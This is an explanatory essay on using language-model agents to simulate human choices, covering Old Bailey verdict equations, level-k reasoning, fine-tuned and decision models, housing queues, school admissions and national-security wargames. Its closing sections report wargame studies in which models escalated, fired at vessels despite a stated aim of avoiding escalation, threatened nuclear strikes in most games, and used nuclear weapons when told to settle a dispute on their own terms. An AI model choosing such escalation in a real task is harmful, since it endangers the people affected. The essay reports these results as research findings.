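An equation describing how people misjudge evidence can apply to cases that nobody has yet decided. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, using historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The agent plays the court, hears evidence and decides whether to convict.

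One of their equations is Grether's model of belief updating. With two possible verdicts, it says that

odds after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. When α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of being guilty (odds of 1 to 4), and the evidence is four times more likely if the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule gives even odds, or 50%. A court with an α of 0.5 gives too little weight to the starting odds and gets 67%. A court with a β of 0.5 gives too little weight to the evidence and gets 33%.

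Cheng and colleagues used past verdicts to estimate α, β and the certainty needed to convict for each of 446 court sessions. On ten of these sessions, they compared agents given the equation with agents given a verbal description of the same tendencies. The table shows how often each model's verdict matched the real one.

| Model | Description in words | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.1% | 80.2% |
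| GPT-5.4 | 73.6% | 78.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.0% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% | 54.9% |

The equation helped the five models at the top of the table, which supports the idea that capable models can imitate mistakes if the researcher specifies them. But Cheng and colleagues do not describe a separate set of test verdicts, so they appear to have estimated the values from the same verdicts the agents had to predict. A session in which the court convicted almost everybody would produce values that favour conviction, and an agent given these values would match more verdicts even if it weighed the evidence quite differently. Estimating the values from half the cases in each session and testing on the rest would remove this advantage.

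An equation can also leave part of the decision unspecified. In another experiment, when GPT-5 heard the strongest prosecution evidence first, it convicted in 87.0% of cases if told to follow Bayes' rule, but in only 26.1% if told to move halfway from the starting belief towards the Bayesian answer. The starting belief was 50%, so whenever Bayes' rule puts the probability of guilt above 50%, the halfway rule does too. A court that convicts whenever guilt is more likely than innocence should therefore have convicted equally often under both rules. GPT-5 seems to have required more certainty than that, although Cheng and colleagues had not told it how much to require.

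Small models had trouble following the equations, and Cheng and colleagues trained them by rewarding them for giving the belief that the equation predicted. This reduced their error by about a quarter on new parameter values, but the improvement didn't always carry over to new kinds of equation. Three small models trained only on Grether's equation all got worse at following a rule for *motivated updating*, in which people hold on to a belief they favour. These tests also measured agreement with equations, not with people.

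The approach needs only a few numbers for each group it represents. But the researcher needs data on human decisions to estimate those numbers, and a good theory of which mistake people are making.

### Limiting how far agents reason

In games, a researcher can also limit how many steps an agent takes in reasoning about others. In the guessing game, for example, the software could stop an agent after one step (level 1) or two (level 2).

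Putting every agent at the same level would not be enough, however. Suppose that 20% of people are at level 0 and their guesses average 50, 50% are at level 1 and guess about 33, and 30% are at level 2 and guess about 22. The overall average is about 33. If every agent in a simulation were at level 1, the average would be about the same, but the guesses would not vary.

It can also be hard to tell which level a player has used. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) explains that in many standard games, different levels can lead to the same action. In the two-player guessing game, for example, a player may choose 0 after many steps of reasoning or after noticing that the lower guess always wins. The paper introduces games in which each level leads to a different choice and uses them to test four models up to level 10.

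A limit that works in one game may not work in another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds that larger models reason more deeply, and that past some size their choices move towards the equilibrium and away from those of people. It also argues that a language model's level of reasoning depends mainly on the type of game, whereas people may change level as they play.

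In *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) structured agents' reasoning without fixing its depth. Some agents guessed in one step, while others predicted the opponent's guess before choosing their own. The researchers also varied how much background the agents received and whether the agents had to consider what kind of person they were. They compared the results with guesses that students and experts made in the two-player game.

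The most elaborate version of Claude 3.5 Haiku came within 0.02 levels of the human average, but it matched the distribution of human guesses less well than a simpler version with no background. Its guesses would have had to move by an average of 16.1 points to match that distribution, compared with 14.3 for the simpler version. About 23% of people guessed 0, which Haiku almost never did. An average level can't describe those people properly, because a guess of 0 corresponds to infinitely many steps under the level-k formula.

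Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the more capable model, generally moved further from the human level as the researchers added structure. A design that works for one model may therefore need retesting on the next release.

Trencsenyi and colleagues also changed the permitted guesses from 0–100 to 100–200. Haiku gave valid guesses more often than Sonnet, and simpler designs generally did better. The researchers then subtracted 100 from each guess and compared the results with the original game, assuming that people would play both versions the same way. That is doubtful, because level-0 players would now average 150, and two-thirds of 150 is 100. A level-1 player would therefore choose the lowest number allowed, whereas in the original game they would have guessed 33. Only new human data could show whether the agents had adapted as people do.

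### Training a model on human choices

The remedies so far change the prompt or the software around the model. Researchers can also *fine-tune* the model itself, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. Centaur, for example, is a language model fine-tuned on transcripts of psychology experiments. This training raises the probability that the model assigns to a participant's actual next choice, given what the participant has already seen and done.

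Assistant training can remove common human mistakes, whereas training on human choices rewards a model for predicting them. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks that were not in its training data and found an average improvement of d = 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.48. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but the result is good evidence that further training doesn't have to make models less human-like.

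Centaur needed far more human data than the other remedies. Its training tasks came from Psych-101, which covers about 60,000 people, judging by the size of its successor, Psych-201. But researchers only have to collect such data once and can then use the model for many tasks. The new tasks in the test were also psychology experiments, and Centaur had each participant's earlier choices as input. It may do less well in a simulated housing queue, where agents' own choices create the history and one tenant's decision changes what is left for the next.

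### Decision models

Another approach is to use a *decision model*. It takes a situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option in a single step instead of writing an answer. For the bicycle offer, it might return 70% for accepting and 30% for waiting. A simulation can then draw each agent's choice from these probabilities.

In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten decision models with eight language models on three sets of human data. They looked most closely at four "frontier" decision models, which score highest on general tests of decision-making.

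Saxena and colleagues measured how well a model matches people's most common responses by drawing one answer from the model and one from people, and counting how often the model's answer is the more popular one among people. If people choose three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a model that always chooses the most popular option wins 50% of these comparisons. A perfect copy of the human distribution wins only 31%, because it sometimes chooses less popular options. So they also measured how closely the model's whole distribution matched the human one.

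| Human data | Match with the spread of responses | Match with common responses |
|---|---|---|
| Survey on how households would react to a change in earnings | Frontier decision models better | No consistent difference |
| Economic games about sharing, trust and risk | Frontier decision models better in 79 of 80 comparisons | Language models better |
| Job applicants choosing between pay and flexible work | Frontier decision models better | Not measured |

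In the household survey, most language models matched the distribution of people's answers less well than a model that gave all seven answers equal probability. In the job experiment, the share of people choosing a job changed gradually as its pay rose. The decision models largely reproduced this gradual change, while the language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other.

The 79 wins make the results for the games look more impressive than they are. People's answers were sometimes spread almost evenly, so an unsure model can score well without knowing much about people. The frontier models beat equal probabilities, but Saxena and colleagues describe them as a middle ground between equal probabilities and the language models' focus on the favourite. The language models also had to choose answers themselves, and might have matched the spread better if they had written out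 percentages, as in Hu and colleagues' study.

Neither kind of model reproduced careless answers. Between 25% and 30% of the job applicants seem to have chosen at random, while most models showed almost no inattention. Saxena and colleagues removed the estimated inattention before comparing people with models, so a researcher who wants to predict the raw choices would have to add random choices back in. For example, if 90% of attentive applicants prefer one of two jobs and 28% of all applicants choose at random, about 79% of all applicants will choose that job.

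Decision models are cheap to run. Saxena and colleagues estimate that 10,000 agents making 50 decisions each would cost $3 to $9 with the cheapest frontier model and $400 to $600 with two of the more expensive language models. The decision models also needed no new human data for these tasks. But the survey and both sets of experiments were public before the models were trained, so some of the answers may have been in the training data. The test therefore can't show how well decision models would do on a new task.

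A decision model could play John when he picks one of four homes or passes, but it could not write to a friend for advice or invent an offer that the researcher had not listed. Saxena and colleagues suggest fine-tuning decision models on human choices, as researchers did with Centaur. That might help them match common responses better, but it would require human data, which they currently don't use.

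## Which people the simulated agent stands for

Making an agent less strategic improves a simulation only if the agent is more strategic than the people it represents. How strategic those people are depends on who they are, what they have to decide and how much practice they have had.

### How far people think ahead

In guessing games, people take about one step of reasoning on average. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play for money in groups of three, each trying to guess two-thirds of the group's average. A player who takes one step expects the other two to guess 50, and should then guess about 29 rather than the 33 that would be best in a large group, because in a group of three a player's own guess noticeably moves the average. The students' average guess was also 29.

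A few students reasoned much further. Barak and Costa-Gomes credited students with high strategic ability only if they passed three tests:

| Test | Students who passed |
|---|---|
| Choose 0 in at least one two-player game, where 0 can't lose | 22.2% |
| Win a game after seeing everybody else's guesses | 81.9% |
| Make a guess that fits their own prediction of what others will do | 23.6% |
| All three | 16.7% |

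Most students could find a winning guess once they knew the other guesses, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. With only 72 students, the 95% confidence interval for the 16.7% runs from about 10% to 27%. The students also came mainly from quantitative subjects, so the share may well be lower among the general public.

People's reasoning also depends on their opponents. When the researchers told the students they were playing against ChatGPT and Claude, the average guess fell to 23, and the share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Some of this may be due to practice, because the games against language models came later. Still, data from people who think they are playing a machine may be a poor baseline for simulating how people deal with each other.

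In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how people approach a game they have never played. They described variants of noughts and crosses to 238 people, who estimated how likely each game was to end in a draw or a win for the first player. The researchers then compared these estimates with those of several programs that simulate games.

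The program that fitted best looks only one move ahead. It favours moves that help its own side or block the opponent, and bases its estimate on about six simulated games. It explained 81% of the variation in people's average estimates, about as much as any program could, given how much people differ. A program that searches about five moves ahead explained 65%, and another that searches far more positions explained 60%. The five-move program also evaluates positions in a more sophisticated way, but the fit got worse when the researchers changed only the depth. All the participants were new to the games, so the result may not apply to experienced players.

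*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* argues that making a model's answers more random won't reproduce the mixture of reasoning levels found among people, because it only scatters the answers around one level. A researcher who wants a mixture has to build it from different kinds of agents, for example by using the methods for making agents less strategic.

### Who turns down a scarce home

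Applicants in a housing queue sometimes refuse an offer for reasons other than holding out for a better one. Singapore's Housing and Development Board gives applicants for new flats a queue number and invites them to choose in that order. The Ministry of National Development (2025) reported that, in four sales, 13% of first-time applicants whose number was within the supply of flats didn't choose one, compared with 48% of those with later numbers.

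Applicants with late numbers choose from what is left, so they would probably refuse more often even if they were no more strategic. The most common reasons applicants gave the Ministry of National Development were that their preferred flats had gone, that they had decided to buy a resale flat, and that they wanted to try another sale. Only the last is clearly a decision to wait for a better offer.

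Differences between groups of applicants were smaller. According to the Ministry of National Development, refusal rates for the smallest flats on sale in 2021 ranged from about 43% for first-time single applicants to 51% for families who had bought before. An agent whose tendency to refuse depends only on its profile would miss the effect of which flats are still available.

Applicants take waiting times into account. In *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design*, Waldinger (2019) studied the public-housing waiting list in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where flats became vacant at random times, so people who applied on different dates faced different waits for the same building. Waldinger explains in *Spotlight* that applicants chose a building more often when its wait was unusually short. This behaviour is strategic in the wide sense, though it doesn't show that they weighed the wait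 correctly.

Whether applicants for public housing wait too long or not long enough can determine which allocation rule works better. Naik and Thakral (2026), in *Choice Errors and Choice Restrictions in Public Housing Allocation*, surveyed 587 current or recent public-housing residents in England and used their preferences to simulate two rules. Under the British rule, applicants can express interest in up to three homes a week and wait as long as they like. Under the American rule, they receive one offer at a time and lose their place after two refusals.

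| Simulated applicants | Average benefit under the British rule | Average benefit under the American rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | £2,150 | £2,305 |
| Present-focused | about £3,000 | about £2,285 |

Rational applicants with high priority hold out for better homes under the British rule, and the queue grows behind them. Present-focused applicants, who give extra weight to what they can have now, accept sooner and let others move up. A council that tested the rules only on rational agents and wanted the highest average benefit would choose the American rule, even though the British rule is much better with present-focused applicants.

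The reversal may require more impatience than real applicants have. Only 18% of the residents showed present focus in the survey, which asked about choices such as an unhealthy snack now or a healthy one later. But the simulation makes everyone present-focused to some degree, by multiplying the value of all later outcomes by 0.7 to 0.9. Naik and Thakral do not simulate a population in which only 18% are present-focused. They suggest their approach could also be useful for organ transplants, where patients may refuse an organ in the hope of a better one.

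### A fee that stops one applicant in ten

Suppose 10% of applicants refuse an acceptable home in the hope of a better one, and everyone else accepts. The council then introduces a fee for waiting that outweighs the value of waiting to every applicant, so refusals fall from 10% to zero.

| Simulated applicants | Refusals before the fee | Refusals after the fee | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|
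| All strategic | 100% | 0% | 100 percentage points |
| None strategic | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 10% strategic | 10% | 0% | 10 points |

The simulation with only strategic agents overstates the effect tenfold, while the one with only non-strategic agents suggests that the fee is useless. If s is the share of strategic applicants, the general formula is

predicted fall = s × fall among strategic applicants + (1 − s) × fall among the others.

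The researcher has to measure s in a similar queue. Using the 16.7% from the guessing games, they would predict a fall of about 17 points, but solving a number puzzle is quite different from turning down a flat.

Matching the refusal rate before the fee isn't enough. Suppose every agent has a 10% chance of refusing by mistake. This population also refuses 10% of offers, but a fee won't prevent mistakes that the agents don't know they are making, so the simulation predicts no fall in refusals. To tell these populations apart, a researcher needs to know why people refuse, or how refusals changed when a similar queue introduced a cost.

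Singapore made such a change in 2023. Home & Decor's *HDB tightens BTO rules* explains that applicants could previously decline twice before moving down the queue. From August, a first-time buyer who declined once lost first-timer status for a year. Two months later, the authorities also stopped people with good queue numbers from entering another sale before their booking appointment, according to the Ministry of National Development.

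The Ministry of National Development reports that refusals fell from 40% to about 19% over the next three sales. This result wouldn't fit a population that always responds to penalties or one that never does. But because of the new rules, people who were unlikely to buy may also have stopped applying, so the drop doesn't measure how many applicants had been holding out. A simulation with a fixed set of applicants would leave out this change in who applies.

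### Sincere and strategic families

Averaging the two one-sided simulations in the right proportions gives the correct answer in the fee example, because one applicant's refusal doesn't affect anyone else's decision. In school admissions, however, a family's result can depend heavily on how strategic the other families are.

Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, analysed the rule that Boston used to assign school places from 1999 to 2005. Each school first admitted children who had listed it as their first choice, in order of priority. The city then considered second choices for the remaining places. A family that listed a popular school first and was rejected could therefore lose a place at its second choice to families who had listed that second school first.

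Some parents understood this well. One parent group, with about 180 members, advised families either to put a less popular school first, or to put a popular one first and a safe one second. Yet nearly 20% of pupils listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two, and 27% of those pupils got none of the schools on their list. In a laboratory experiment by Chen and Sönmez, only about 20% of participants ranked schools truthfully under this rule. So many more people may act strategically in school choice than in guessing games, though it takes more skill to misstate a preference to one's advantage than just to misstate it.

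An example from Pathak and Sönmez, with names added, shows what happens when the two kinds of family compete. Schools A, B and C have one place each. Sam prefers A, then B, then C, but he has the lowest priority at A and the highest at B. Maya and Leo both want B most, and Leo has priority over Maya there.

| Who acts strategically | Sam's school |
|---|---|
| Nobody | A, his first choice |
| Maya and Leo | C, his last choice |
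| Everybody | B, his second choice |

If all three are truthful, Sam gets A because nobody else lists it first. If Maya is strategic, she sees that she would lose B to Leo, so she lists A first and gets it instead of Sam. Leo takes B in the same round, even though Sam has higher priority there, and Sam is left with C. If Sam's family is strategic too, it lists B first and gets it.

No average of the first and last rows can give Sam his last choice, so a researcher has to put sincere and strategic agents into the same simulation. Running them separately and combining the results would not show the harm to sincere families.

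The mix of sincere and strategic families also affects who supports reform. In 2005, Boston switched to deferred acceptance, where honesty is the best strategy. The leader of the parents' group opposed the change, although earlier theory implied that if all families were strategic, they should all welcome it. Pathak and Sönmez's explanation is that strategic families can gain from the old rule at the expense of sincere ones. A simulation made only of strategic agents would not have reproduced this reason for opposition.

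### When a more strategic agent is the better choice

A city that wants to find loopholes in a new admissions rule should use the most strategic agents available. Even if few parents would discover a loophole themselves, a parents' group can teach it to others. Such a test can show that a loophole exists, but estimating how many families will use it requires a realistic mixture of more and less strategic agents.

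More strategic agents may also suit simulations of people who repeat a task, get clear feedback and have enough at stake to make learning worthwhile, as in the repeated secretary problem. High stakes alone are not enough, since Naik and Thakral point to evidence that the preferences people report in high-stakes allocation are substantially biased.

An agent that is strategic from the start will still not reproduce how people learn as they play. In public-goods games, people typically begin by contributing about half their tokens and then gradually give less. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, contributions by agents based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models stayed flat or rose, regardless of model size. Such an agent might match people in one round but not in the next.

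### Simulating experts

*Prompting for Policy* (2025) tested how well agents represent economic forecasters, who as experts seem to be among the people capable agents should represent best. It gave agents 2,368 different profiles and had them answer 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The agents were about as accurate as the real forecasters, though their forecasts varied much less. A central bank could use the agents for an average forecast, but they would understate how much experts disagree.

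The main historical test for strategic decisions is the wargame in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which 214 national-security experts played in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan, first on rules for using force and then on how to respond after a new weapon had killed Chinese militia members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same scenario.

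| Player | Actions chosen about as often as by experts, out of 21 | Chance of an aggressive second move after an aggressive first | Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but this is weak evidence that the older model is the better stand-in even for trained strategists. A match means only that Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how often the model and the experts chose an action. The count also treats all actions as equally important, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than the newer models to fire at Chinese vessels. It did so more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 came closest to the experts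 in how much a de-escalatory first move reduced the chance of an aggressive second one.

None of the models responded to the players' backgrounds. Lamparth and colleagues described all the members of a team as strict pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference in the actions chosen. A researcher using models like these can't create a realistic mixture of players just by writing different profiles. The simulated team members also rarely disagreed, even when the instructions emphasised discussion.

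*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison, but with students rather than experts. Groups of students had played countries or organisations in four crisis exercises, choosing one economic, one security and one political action per round. Six models received the same briefings and options. In the first round, they chose the same action as the students between 25% (Grok 4.1) and 54% (Gemini 3) of the time, with GPT-5.2 at 46%.

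In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about the same as the 17% to 33% expected from picking at random among the three to six options for each choice. Part of the fall occurred because the wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, had no second round. The 63 first-round decisions imply that only about one group of students played each role. Nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first, so even 54% agreement is hard to judge.

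An agent's goals may matter as much as its skill. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) describes a wargame played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Threats of nuclear strikes occurred in 95% of the games.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result from a simulation of two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. When the agents set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the agents used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, and agents could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so the goal may not explain the whole difference from the King's study. But a researcher who gives an agent representing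 an expert a goal that the expert doesn't have could easily mistake the result for a prediction of what the expert would do.

Sometimes a simulated expert only has to be a good opponent. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from NSI, a national-security institute at George Mason University, describes a game in which players from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russian team. The agents weighed Russia's presumed priorities, institutions and limits on escalation before each decision. NSI concludes that AI can put sustained and effective pressure on human decision-makers. That is a good reason to use AI in training, but it doesn't show that Russian officials would have made the same choices.
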